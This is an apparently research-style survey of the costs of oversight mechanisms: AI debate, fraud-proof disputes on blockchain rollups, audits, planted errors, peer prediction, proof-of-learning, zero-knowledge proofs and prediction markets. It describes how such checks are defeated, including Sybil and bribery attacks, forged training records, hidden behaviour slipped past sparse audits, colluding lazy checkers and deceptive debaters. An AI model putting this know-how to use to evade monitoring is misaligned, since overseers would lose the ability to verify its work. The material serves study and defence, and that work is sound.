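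Win rates at equal effort can't replace this measurement. In Hirshleifer and Osborne's contest model, α sets how strongly effort affects the result. When both sides make equal effort, the honest side's chance of winning is F, the judge's view of the merits, regardless of α. If we apply the model to the human judges who were right 57.6% of the time, F is 0.576, but α could have any value. To reach even odds, a dishonest side would need 1.4 times the honest side's effort if α is 1, and about 21 times the honest side's effort if α is 0.1.

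Some studies have used debaters of unequal strength. In the 2025 belief experiment, o3 won more than 70% of its debates against weaker models, but the questions had no agreed answer. Khan and colleagues made debaters stronger with best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts several speeches and keeps the best one. The number of drafts would be a convenient unit of effort. An experimenter could limit the dishonest side to one draft and give the honest side more drafts until that side won half its debates.

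The tasks would also have to change. In most of these experiments, the honest side could find the error by reading a passage or working through a solution that a competent model can check. A model that is good at finding such errors may still be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. To test this, researchers could plant one false step in a long argument without telling either debater where it is, then lengthen the argument until the honest side starts to lose.

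## Disputes backed by deposits and attackers who outspend honest parties

In some disputes, an honest party can always find the false step, however long the argument is. For example, if two people disagree about the output of a computer program, each can run the program and compare every intermediate result with the other's. The honest side can lose only by running out of money or time.

Refereed computation lets a weak judge, called the referee, settle such disagreements. Like recursive debate, it shrinks a large dispute to one small enough to check. Suppose Daria claims that a program reaches a certain state (the full contents of the computer's memory) after 1,024 steps, and Charlie disagrees. They agree on the starting state and the rule for each step.

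1. Daria posts a fingerprint of the state after step 512. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that would almost certainly differ if any part of the state did.
2. Charlie compares it with his own run. If the fingerprints match, the first error is in the second half. If not, it is in the first half.
3. Daria posts the midpoint of the half that Charlie disputes, and they repeat the process. After ten halvings, one step remains.
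4. The referee carries out that step and rules for whoever was right about it.

A dispute over a program with a trillion steps needs only 40 halvings to reach a single step. Obfuscated arguments can't arise, because comparing fingerprints at each split shows which half contains the first difference between the two runs. A dishonest party can post random fingerprints without running the program, so the honest party may still do more work, but it knows in advance how much.

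Optimistic rollups use this procedure to protect large sums of money. A rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum, a public blockchain where computation is expensive. Someone posts the result to Ethereum with a bond, and the result becomes final unless someone disputes it within about a week. A program on Ethereum acts as the referee. An attacker who got a false result accepted could withdraw other people's money. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value held by the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025.

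This makes rollups a real-money test of debate-like protocols, with anonymous opponents who have strong incentives to cheat. The test has produced little data so far. A commenter on Shoup's *Fraud Proof Protocols*, a research note on rival designs, said that the dispute game is "really not happening". The figures below therefore come from theorems and price estimates rather than from actual attacks.

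### How one attacker exhausts many defenders

*Fraud proofs war* (Donno, 2024) explains that an attacker can try to outlast a rollup's defenders economically by posing as many participants, although rollup designers originally hoped that a single honest challenger would be enough. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) shows how this Sybil attack works against Arbitrum's original protocol, in which each party had to defend its own claim.

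If each party fights one dispute at a time, an attacker with many accounts can cause long delays. One account posts a false result, and all the others back the correct one. The attacker arranges for these other accounts to dispute the false claim first, and each loses on purpose, as slowly as the rules allow. A dispute can last two challenge periods of about a week each, so 50 accounts can delay the outcome for almost two years. Because of this attack, Arbitrum let only a short list of well-known parties take part.

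Running all the disputes at once removes the delay but multiplies the cost. Honest parties can't tell who else is honest, so each has to post a bond and fight every false claim. Ten honest parties facing 100 fake accounts would have to pay for 1,000 disputes. Bonds large enough to deter fake accounts would also exclude honest people with little money.

### Committing to the whole history

Attackers posing as defenders could post the correct final state and then lose on purpose by giving a wrong midpoint, because they had committed only to the final state. In 2022, Nehab and Teixeira, researchers at the rollup developer Cartesi, closed this loophole by making each party commit to the whole history of the computation.

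To commit to a history, a party takes the fingerprint of the state after every step. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and takes the fingerprint of each pair, repeating this until one fingerprint is left, the root of a Merkle tree. Anyone who later posts a midpoint must include a short proof that it belongs to this tree. A party that has committed to the true history can therefore make only true moves.

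It no longer matters who makes a move, so if one defender vanishes or turns out to be working for the attacker, a stranger can continue from the same point. The honest side needs only one bond behind the true result, however many people help to defend it. The 1,000 disputes in the example fall to 100.

The number of false claims still grows with the attacker's budget. Protocols differ mainly in how much the honest side must spend on each one.

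### Resisting a $100 million attack

In *Dave*, Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) compare three designs by how much the honest side needs against an attacker willing to burn a given sum. They give 51% of that sum for Optimism's design, 13.4% for Arbitrum's newer protocol, BoLD, and an amount that grows only logarithmically for Dave, their own design. On these figures, resisting a $100 million attack would take $51 million on Optimism and $13.4 million on Arbitrum, but both estimates are too low.

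In Optimism's design, every move in a dispute needs a bond. L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet* lists the first bond as 0.08 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the bond rises by about 9.5% at each further level. Answering a false claim therefore takes slightly more money than making it. Optimism's *Run a fault proof challenger* says honest actors together must be able to outspend an attacker, which means having more than $100 million. The 51% makes sense as a share of what both sides spend, since it is slightly more than the attacker's share.

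BoLD makes the attacker pay more than the honest side. Arbitrum recommends a bond of 3,600 ether for a claim about the rollup's state, 555 ether for a dispute at the next level of detail, and 79 ether at the finest level. A false claim at one level can force the honest side to post one bond at the level below. The attacker therefore risks 3,600 ether for every 555 the honest side must post, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. Arbitrum puts the ratio at 6.46 to 1 after allowing for very high transaction fees.

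The honest side then needs 15.5% of what the attacker spends, or $15.5 million. The 13.4% is again the honest share of the combined total, because 1/7.46 is 13.4%. Nehab and colleagues also say that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's funds would win, which implies 15.4%. Figures in *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a later post by the Dave team, fit this reading. Against an attacker who burns 1 million ether, the post gives the amount the honest side needs as 1 million ether in Optimism and 150,000 in BoLD.

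The honest side seems to need the 3,600 ether behind the true claim as well, since Arbitrum's ratio compares the cost of each additional false claim with the cost of answering it. At $2,000 per ether, the price Shoup uses, that adds $7.2 million. The honest side gets most of this money back after it wins, but must have it available within days. Arbitrum addresses this with a pool where strangers can combine deposits without trusting one another.

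A fixed ratio may not be enough when the prize is very large. If honest parties could raise $100 million in time, an attacker would need $646 million to exhaust them, far less than the roughly $10 billion that Berger and colleagues estimate would be at stake on Arbitrum. Higher ratios are possible, but a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a bond of about 1 million ether just to open a challenge.

#### Making false claims fight one another

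Dave's tournament avoids this problem. In each round, the protocol divides the surviving claims into small groups and matches every claim against every other in its group. With groups of four, the true claim never has more than three opponents at once. Only one claim can win each group, so the false claims mostly eliminate one another.

A claim that runs out of time may be false, or an attacker may have blocked its moves from reaching Ethereum. The protocol therefore removes a claim only after it has failed to win its group 21 times. An attacker has to block a claim for at least eight hours to make it lose a round. The designers assume that nobody can block transactions for more than a week in total, so an attacker can make the true claim lose at most 20 rounds.

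The number of rounds in the tournament grows with the logarithm of the number of false claims. In an example by Nehab and colleagues, an attacker loses 3 million ether on a million fake accounts, while one honest defender needs about 10 ether. At $2,000 per ether, an attacker with $100 million could post about 16,700 false claims at 3 ether each. The tournament would last roughly 42 rounds and cost the defender about 9 ether, including the bond, or less than $20,000.

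#### Tuning the bond, or proving everything

Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, objects that *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* compares Dave only with the version of BoLD that has several levels of disputes. Dave uses a validity proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, to settle the last step of a match. With the same technology, BoLD would need only one level, a version that Nehab and colleagues do include in their original paper. If the attacker has a budget T, each bond is B, and rebutting a false claim costs P, then the honest side needs at most

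C = (T/B)·P + B

The first term is the cost of rebutting T/B false claims, and the second is the honest side's own bond. A larger bond reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when B = √(T·P), which gives C = 2√(T·P). With T = 50,000 ether and Shoup's estimate of 1.3 ether for P, the best bond is 255 ether and the honest side needs 510 ether, or about $1 million. If nobody knows the attacker's budget in advance, the protocol can raise the bond with each new claim, at a somewhat higher cost to the honest side.

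Shoup also describes a hybrid in which the honest side disputes false claims one by one until there are around ten, then produces a validity proof of the whole result instead. He estimates that the honest side would never need more than 1.8 ether, however much the attacker spent. Proving every result would remove the need for disputes but could cost about $14 million a year. Coutinho and Teixeira (2025), in *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, name four projects that have adopted related designs but question the claim that step-by-step disputes are obsolete.

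| Design | Honest side needs against $100 million | Cost ratio | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Over $100 million | Just over 1 | 1 to 2.5 weeks |
| BoLD, recommended bonds | $15.5 million, plus a $7.2 million bond | 0.15 to 0.23 | About 1 week |
| BoLD, one level | $1 million | 0.01 | About 1 week |
| Dave | $20,000 | 0.0002 | About 1 month |
| Shoup's hybrid | $3,600 | 0.00004 | About 1 week |

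Dave's low cost comes with a longer delay, and Shoup argues that causing that delay is too cheap. A single false claim with a 3-ether bond adds 1.75 days. If everyone wanted to withdraw money from Arbitrum at that moment, the lost interest would be about 200 ether. In reply to a commenter, Shoup estimated the loss at 1.4 ether under ordinary conditions, or 24 ether if the attacker timed the delay to catch one very large withdrawal. The 3-ether bond therefore exceeds the loss on a typical day but not in a well-timed attack. Nehab and colleagues prefer to risk delay rather than theft, and have proposed a variant that would roughly halve the delay.

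Another way to limit the capital the honest side needs is to pay its winnings sooner. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a protocol in which the rewards from one round of disputes fund the bonds for the next. If the number of disputes doubles each round, ten rounds are enough to handle 1,000 challengers, and the honest party's own deposit stays constant.

Optimism supplements deposits with security overrides, which it says would have to protect users' funds if honest challengers ran out of money. A designated guardian can reject the outcome of a bad dispute, and Optimism delays bond payouts so that mistakes can be reversed. These measures protect users, but they bring back the trusted authority that open disputes were meant to replace.

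### Winning without getting paid

An honest challenger also needs a reason to take part. Most rollups offer the challenger some or all of the bond posted with a false claim. In *Hollow Victory*, Lee (2025) shows how an attacker can prevent honest challengers from receiving most of this reward.

Let D be the proposer's bond and α the fraction of it that goes to the winning challenger. An attacker who has posted a false claim, and sees an honest party challenge it, can use a second account to challenge the claim too. The attacker then loses to that account first, so the total loss is only

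(1 − α)·D

If α is 1, the attacker loses nothing except fees. L2BEAT notes the same weakness in Optimism, where winners receive the losers' entire stake and fake accounts can play one another at no cost.

An attacker without a second account could auction the right to win. The attacker promises to lose first to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the reward is worth close to 100 ether to every challenger, with valuations spread evenly over a range μ of 1 ether. With n bidders, the winner's expected surplus is

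μ/(n + 1)

before the cost of taking part, c. With nine bidders, the winner keeps 0.1 ether on average and the attacker recovers about 99.8. More competition among honest challengers makes the attack cheaper.

Lee concludes that challengers have a reason to join if μ > c·(n + 1). This condition is too weak, because losing bidders also pay c and each bidder wins only one time in n. A bidder profits on average only if μ > c·n·(n + 1). In the example, taking part would have to cost less than 0.011 ether instead of 0.1.

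Lee proposes holding rewards in escrow and using a commit-reveal procedure, in which participants post sealed moves and open them later. Arbitrum instead keeps α low, setting aside only 1% of confiscated funds for defenders, so an attacker who loses to their own second account gets almost nothing back. Arbitrum also wants to stop honest parties from wasting money in a race to make each move first. But an honest stranger who risks hundreds of ether earns little. Arbitrum plans to refund transaction fees, but anyone claiming the bounty must pass identity checks and wait for a vote. Small rewards also make the verifier's dilemma worse.

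### Bribing block producers

Even a well-funded defender can lose if its moves never reach the referee. Every 12 seconds, one participant in Ethereum chooses which transactions go into the next block. Berger and colleagues study an attacker who bribes these block producers to leave out the honest side's moves.

In their basic model, the challenge period lasts T blocks and the defender must get N moves recorded. For each block, the defender offers a payment and the attacker can outbid it. Only the winner of the block pays. If the defender has a budget D, the attacker can guarantee victory exactly when its own budget A satisfies

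A ≥ D·(T − N + 1)/N

The defender's best strategy is to offer D/N every time. To win, the attacker has to match that offer in T − N + 1 blocks, while the defender needs to succeed in only N blocks.

A one-week challenge period is about 50,000 blocks, and a BoLD dispute takes at most about 60 moves, so the attacker needs 832 times the defender's budget. If the attacker is willing to spend $10 billion, the defender needs $12 million. Shortening the challenge period to one day would make rollups more convenient but raise the amount the defender needs to $84 million.

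Two features of Ethereum could further reduce how much money the defender needs. About 2% of block producers use default software that fills blocks with the transactions offering the highest fees. To keep a move out of one of these blocks, the attacker has to fill the whole block with better-paid transactions, which costs about 60 times what the defender spends. The defender then needs $5.6 million. Ethereum's developers are also considering committees whose members can each insist on including a transaction. With 20 members, an attacker would have to bribe all of them, and the defender would need less than $1 million.

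These figures assume a single dispute. An attacker who also posts many false claims can force the defender to make more moves, and doubling N roughly doubles the budget the defender needs. Berger and colleagues leave this combined attack for future work.

### Disputes over machine-learning results

Refereed computation can also check machine-learning work done by unknown providers. *Verde* (2025), by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, has several providers run the same training or inference job. If their results differ, the referee finds the first training step where they diverge, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only that operation. The customer gets the right result as long as one provider is honest.

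This works only if honest providers get identical results, which ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and a referee comparing fingerprints would treat the two results as a dispute. Verde includes a software library that makes all hardware use the same order, which slows the computation somewhat.

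*TAO* (2025), by Yao and colleagues, allows small differences instead. For each operation, it sets a mathematical limit on rounding error and a second limit, 100 to 1,000 times tighter, based on measurements from several types of chip. When a dispute narrows to a single operation, the referee can check the result against the mathematical limit, or a small committee can vote using the measured one. The tighter test therefore needs an honest majority on the committee, whereas refereed computation normally needs only one honest party. In tests, TAO added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and attacks designed to stay within the measured limits never succeeded.

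*Refereed Learning* (2025), by Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, applies the approach to a problem closer to oversight, deciding which of two opaque models is more accurate. Two competing provers, one of them honest, help a learner with few resources. The learner can choose a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one while checking the true answer to only one input. With a single untrusted prover, the learner would have to check almost every input.

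The honest prover may have to do far more work than the learner. If the models take d-bit inputs and disagree on only a few inputs, finding those few can require trying nearly all 2^d. For 100-bit inputs, that is about 10^30 trials. This brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### When the disputed step is a human judgment

Alvarez and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the starting state and on a rule that determines each next state. Questions about whether a plan is safe or an argument is sound have no such starting state or rule. Two honest people may break such a question down differently, or answer the same small question differently. They would then commit to different histories, and the protocol would treat them as opponents. BoLD and Dave are affordable because honest strangers can defend one claim together, and they could no longer do so here. TAO's solution doesn't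 carry over easily either, since nobody has a standard measure of how far apart two judgments may be before one counts as wrong.

Committing to a full history also requires someone to write it out. Doubly-efficient debate does this for arguments short enough to write down, but recursive debate is meant for arguments that are too long. Even with a complete written record, a dishonest debater could still shift the meaning of a term, as with "the iceberg" in the physics debates.

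Deposits are also riskier for the honest side when a human judges the dispute, because the judge sometimes gets the last step wrong. A rollup's referee executes that step exactly, so an honest party that makes all its moves in time gets its bond back. If the honest side must match its opponent's bond and earns 1% of that bond for winning, it loses money on average when the human judge is wrong more than about 1% of the time. Raising the reward to the opponent's full bond would make honest participation profitable on average whenever the judge is right more than half the time, but it would also let an attacker recover its bond by losing to a second account of its own.

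## Paying for checks when fraud is rare and forgery is cheap

A bond deters cheating only if somebody checks the claim it backs. When nobody cheats, checkers have nothing to find, so it is hard to tell whether they are still looking.

### Why successful deterrence undoes itself

Suppose a check costs c and the checker earns R for each fraud it catches. If a fraction p of claims are fraudulent, a check earns p·R on average, so it covers its cost only if p ≥ c/R. With c = 1 and R = 100, a self-interested checker stops checking once fewer than 1% of claims are fraudulent. Raising the reward to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.1%, but no finite reward lowers it to zero.

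This is the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no payment scheme can make honesty on both sides a stable outcome if reports are only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. If everyone submits honest work, every check ends in "success", so a checker who reports "success" without looking gets the same pay and avoids the cost of checking. Once checkers stop looking, workers can again cheat without being caught.

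The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which providers sometimes cheat and the checker sometimes checks. Suppose a cheat gains G and loses L if caught, while each check costs c and catching a fraud earns the checker R. A cheater breaks even when the checker examines a fraction G/L of claims, and the checker breaks even when a fraction c/R of claims are fraudulent. The fraud rate therefore depends only on the checker's costs and rewards. If c/R is 1% and G/L is 10%, then 0.9% of all claims are frauds that nobody catches. Doubling the penalty halves the amount of checking but leaves the fraud rate at 1%, so uncaught frauds rise slightly, to 0.95% of claims. Zhao and colleagues say that opML, a system for checking machine-learning results on a blockchain, reaches this kind of equilibrium, with a constant share of providers cheating.

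Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, run into the same problem with bonds. In their protocol, an agent posts a bond with each piece of work, anyone can challenge the work, and later challengers can contest each ruling. They require

B > F/P_e

where B is the bond, F is the cost of a challenge and P_e is the estimated probability of an error. This is the checker's condition again, with the bond as the reward. If a challenge costs $50, the bond must exceed $500 when one result in ten is wrong, and $50,000 when one in a thousand is.

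Shi and Joo conclude that honesty is the best strategy whatever others do. However, they use P_e both for the chance that a result is wrong and for the chance that someone challenges a wrong result. Deterrence drives the chance of a wrong result towards zero, and then no bond is large enough to sustain the chance of a challenge. For tasks that attract little attention, they suggest funding challengers to investigate even when they expect no profit. Whoever funds these challengers still has to find out whether they are investigating. Shi and Joo report no experiments.

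### Planting errors for checkers to find

An overseer can plant errors in a fraction f of claims and reward checkers for finding them as if they were real frauds. If a fraction p of claims are fraudulent, each catch earns R and each check costs c, then checking is worthwhile whenever (f + p)·R ≥ c, which can hold even if p is zero. With c = 1 and R = 100, planting errors in 1% of claims is enough. Auditors of AI systems use a related device, the canary query.

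The rewards for planted errors then cost 1 per claim on average, the same as the checks. With a larger reward, such as R = 10,000, the operator can plant errors in as few as one claim in 10,000, but still pays an average of 1 per claim. Planting errors ensures that the operator gets real checks for the money, but it doesn't make the checks cheaper.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a checker who can recognise them will collect the rewards and ignore everything else. Even a checker who finds every planted error has been tested only on the kinds of error the operator knows how to make, and may still miss frauds the operator can't imagine.

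An attention test checks that someone has done the work without planting anything false. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, designed one for rollups, where checkers are supposed to recompute every result. It works as follows:

1. The proposer posts a fingerprint of the rollup's new state, as usual.
2. A program on Ethereum occasionally selects a checker at random.
3. The checker has a limited time to submit the two smaller fingerprints that combine to give the posted one. Someone who has recomputed the state will have both.
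4. The program combines them and compares the result. A checker who doesn't answer pays a penalty, and a mismatch starts a dispute.

A successful test adds only one short transaction. In Lee's game-theoretic analysis, penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of periods can keep all checkers attentive, though nobody has yet tried this on a working rollup. These figures depend on the cost of checking. With ten checkers, a test in 1% of periods and a $1,000 penalty, a checker who never looks loses $1 per period on average, so the test alone motivates only checkers who can do the work for less than $1 per period. The test also can't distinguish a checker who recomputed the state from one who got the two fingerprints from somebody else.

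### Paying checkers by comparing their reports

Planted errors work best when a trusted operator remembers where they are. Many blockchain systems have no such operator, and a checker's report may take as much effort to verify as the original claim. Peer prediction avoids both problems by paying each checker according to how its report compares with those of other checkers. Zhao and colleagues see Bitcoin as an informal example, since miners earn their reward only if other miners build on their block. That works partly because checking a block takes almost no effort.

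Rewarding agreement alone fails when fraud is rare, because checkers can agree by always reporting "success". Zhao and colleagues therefore add planted errors to peer prediction, which pays checkers by comparing their reports and never uses the true answer. Suppose 10% of claims contain planted errors, a check costs 1, and two checkers each receive 2 when their reports agree and pay 18 when they differ. If both check honestly, each earns 2 − 1 = 1 per claim. A lazy checker who always reports "success" agrees with an honest one 90% of the time and earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0.

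The guarantee depends on the other checkers being honest. If both checkers are lazy and always report "success", they always agree and each earns 2, twice as much as for honest work. A checker who becomes honest while the other stays lazy loses 1 per claim. Zhao and colleagues set the payments so that the scheme can withstand some colluding or malicious checkers, but this doesn't help if nearly everyone is lazy from the start.

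They also assume that checkers make mistakes independently. Copies of one AI model would tend to miss the same errors, and a scheme that pays for agreement would reward them for doing so.

### Random audits and forfeited bonds

Audits avoid the dilemma by fixing the rate of checking in advance, so that it doesn't fall when fraud does. Suppose a provider receives R for a task, can gain G by cheating, and has posted a bond S. An auditor checks a random fraction p of tasks and always recognises bad work. A cheater who fails an audit loses both the payment and the bond, so cheating doesn't pay if

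p·(R + S) ≥ G, or S ≥ G/p − R

If honest work costs 60% of the payment and cheating saves 80% of that cost, then G is 0.48R. The bond must be at least 3.8 times the payment if auditors check 10% of tasks, 8.6 times if they check 5%, and 47 times if they check 1%.

Honest providers have to post these bonds too. If the auditor wrongly fails 1% of the honest work it checks, the average loss at the minimum bond is 1% of G, whatever the audit rate. But rarer audits require larger bonds, which tie up more capital and make each loss larger, though less frequent.

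The required bond can become absurdly large if the cheater has a motive other than saving effort. A provider paid R to review code might gain 1,000R by letting a particular flaw through. If 10% of tasks are audited, the bond would have to be 9,999 times the payment.

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, simulated bonds and audits as part of a system for sharing revenue from AI-generated images. In the simulation, 100 software agents chose between honesty and cheating over 500 rounds and learned from their payoffs.

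| Rules in the simulation | Honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits or penalties | 1.2% |
| Bonds and 10% audits | 89.1% |
| Bonds, 10% audits and reputation | 95.7% |
| Bonds and 100% audits | 98.8% |

Auditing everything costs ten times as much as the auditing in the researchers' own design (third row). In that design, a failed audit also damages a provider's reputation and reduces its future income. The researchers estimate that this has the same effect as raising the audit rate from 10% to about 14%.

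The extreme figures probably reflect how the agents learn. To keep exploring, they still choose at random about 2.4% of the time in the last round. If half of those choices go against an agent's preference, a population that always prefers cheating will be honest 1.2% of the time, and one that always prefers honesty, 98.8%. By the same calculation, about 10% of the agents facing bonds and a 10% audit rate had learned to prefer cheating, and adding reputation cut this to about 3%. Some of these cheaters may have been lucky with the audits for long enough to learn to prefer cheating.

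Shi and colleagues also varied the costs and savings at random to see how large a bond would be safe. They recommend a bond of seven times the payment when the audit rate is 10%. At audit rates below 5%, even a bond of 15 times the payment, the largest they tried, did not deter cheating in 99% of cases. They call this an ungovernable threshold, but their formula gives a sufficient bond for any audit rate above zero, so the practical limit is how much money honest providers can post.

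#### An experiment with spot checks

Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested audits on language models in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*. One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader proposing financial positions, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader attached up to four checkable claims, such as that the risk was within an agreed limit. The risk manager audited 30% of proposals. When it checked one randomly chosen claim per audit, 0.6% of approved proposals broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when it checked all four.

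The payoffs in Bańka and Chudziak's model don't support their conclusion that the threat of a spot check deterred false claims almost as well as a full audit. Ignoring small differences in the effort of writing, cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection reaches V/(V + L), where V is the gain from a successful cheat and L is the penalty. Detection must therefore be at least 33% likely in their standard setting (V = 1, L = 2) and 67% likely in the setting with more temptation (V = 2, L = 1). Auditing 30% of proposals can't reach either threshold, yet bad approvals stayed at 0.2% and 0.4%.

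The single-claim audits also never found an inconsistency, while 26% of the four-claim audits did. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 seldom tried to cheat, perhaps because of its training. Bad approvals stayed below 1% even without audits. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a model determined to deceive.

It does show that checkable claims can help an honest party. The risk manager approved at most 9% of acceptable proposals close to the limits when traders could submit only the proposal, and more than 96% when they could attach claims.

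### Proving that a developer trained a model as claimed

Some claims are so expensive to check that even a few audits are a burden. A developer might say that it trained a model on certain data, or that a rented data centre carried out every training step it charged for. Repeating the training is the obvious check, but it costs as much as the original run.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking only parts of a training run. Training adjusts a model's weights over many small steps, each using a batch of data. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the steps that led to the next set, and compares its result with that set. The two need to match only within a tolerance, because different hardware gives slightly different results.

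To save work, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most. If each pass through the data has 1,000 steps and the developer saves the weights every 100, repeating one segment per pass takes 10% of the original computation. The developer's main extra requirement is storage. At 16-bit precision, 1,000 saved copies of a model with 2 billion parameters take up about 4 terabytes.

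Jia and colleagues required that checking a proof take no more computation than training the model, and that forging one take no less. The second requirement rules out what they call a dishonest spoof, a proof that takes less computation to produce than honest training, and so keeps the cost ratio at or below 1. Their analysis and experiments suggested that the scheme met this requirement against the forgeries they considered.

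In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the seven original designers of proof-of-learning and a new colleague, Congyu Fang, showed that forgeries could pass verification under many different settings. These forgeries took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones did. Stricter verification settings could stop a previously published attack, but not the new ones.

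The weaknesses came from the tolerance for hardware noise and from checking only part of the record. Nobody understands the effects of noise well enough to choose a tolerance that accepts all honest runs and rejects all false ones. Fang and colleagues also showed that a provably secure scheme would require progress on open problems in learning theory. One is whether someone who already has the finished model can produce a valid training history with less computation than training took.

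#### Making forgery unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, responded by aiming for a weaker guarantee. Their scheme allows some forgeries to succeed but is designed so that none is worth attempting. The trainer must use assigned random seeds, which removes most of the variation between honest runs and allows a much tighter tolerance. The verifier then repeats randomly chosen stages of the training.

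A simplified version shows why very few checks can be enough. Suppose a trainer fakes 10% of the stages and the verifier repeats one randomly chosen stage. The trainer saves at most 10% of its costs but has a 10% chance of losing its whole payment. If the payment exceeds the cost of training, cheating earns less on average than honest training.

For a run with E passes through the data, the full scheme's checking costs are proportional to the training cost times (log E)/E, or times 1/E if the trainer posts a bond about as large as its reward. Ignoring constant factors, checking 100 passes adds 4.6% to the training cost without the bond and 1% with it. The verifiers get planted errors to find, so they have a reason to do the checks.

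This guarantee applies to trainers who cheat to save computation. A trainer who wants to insert a hidden behaviour might alter one stage in 100 and gain far more than that stage's computation is worth. A single random check would catch the alteration 1% of the time, so the audit condition would require the trainer to risk losing 100 times what it hoped to gain.

#### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking to the trainer's side. The software records a compact fingerprint of the model before and after every update, along with a fingerprint of the data. It signs these records and links them in a chain, so later changes to them are detectable. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates during training to check that they match the declared procedure. Anyone can then check the record without retraining the model.

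For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In tests on language models, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research found necessary for effective poisoning. Smaller changes are harder to catch. Repeating 1% of updates has a 95% chance of finding at least one of 300 altered updates, but only a 1% chance of finding a single altered one.

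The working version also requires trust in a program that runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to protect the signing process, and assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or modify it. Their security proof relies instead on a cryptographic method of showing that the program ran correctly, but they replaced that method in the working version to save time. The assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but it is much riskier when the trainer is a company with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

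### Zero-knowledge proofs make the prover pay

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need to trust the trainer's computers. It is a validity proof, like the one that settles the last step of a match in Dave, but it also hides private inputs such as model weights. The verifier can check it in seconds or less, which largely removes the verifier's dilemma because the cost of checking, c, is close to zero. The trainer would have to break the cryptography to make a false proof pass.

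The honest prover does almost all the work. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a fixed model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours on one processor, though the training itself takes a few minutes.

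Proofs are slow partly because they use exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. Proofs must also account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one fine-tuning step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although processing one layer at a time lets the work fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

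*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer first commits to the weights, so it can't change them later. An auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The amount of work doesn't depend on the length of the training run. The table compares this with proofs of individual training steps, though the systems ran on different hardware.

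| What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full training step (Kaizen, 2024) | 10 million | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| One fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | Seconds or less |
| Score on a 512-token test (zkLLMPoT) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Score on a 512-token test (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

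The zkLLMPoT times are sums of measurements for the main operations. They leave out a one-off commitment to the weights, which takes 2 to 3.5 minutes for the smaller models. A good score also doesn't show what else the developer taught the model, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a score as a general guarantee of safety or origin.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes statistical proofs, a faster way to check a model's answers. The provider commits to a record of the computation and reveals a small part of it for inspection, which adds only milliseconds. But nobody has yet shown that these proofs are secure against a provider that fabricates the whole record.

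*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs also can't cover every computation that consults an outside source, such as a person or a laboratory experiment, even if the prover and the checker can work much longer than the computation takes. If the source signs each answer, such proofs become possible, and both proving and checking are efficient. A developer could then prove that it had used people's ratings correctly without revealing them, but the proof would not show that the ratings were right.

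## Markets: the capital needed to distort a price and to correct it

Audits and planted errors need an overseer who decides how often to check and how much to pay. A prediction market leaves those decisions to traders, who buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a claim proves true and nothing if it proves false. The share price is therefore an estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Traders who know better can profit by correcting the price, but someone with enough money can distort it, and correcting it then takes capital too.

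### Betting on the judge's final view

An election market settles when the votes are in, but no such event will settle whether an AI system's plan is safe. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed using a person's opinion after hearing the arguments instead. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes the procedure, which trains two models:

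1. The market model predicts what answer a person will give at the end.
2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects to change this prediction most.
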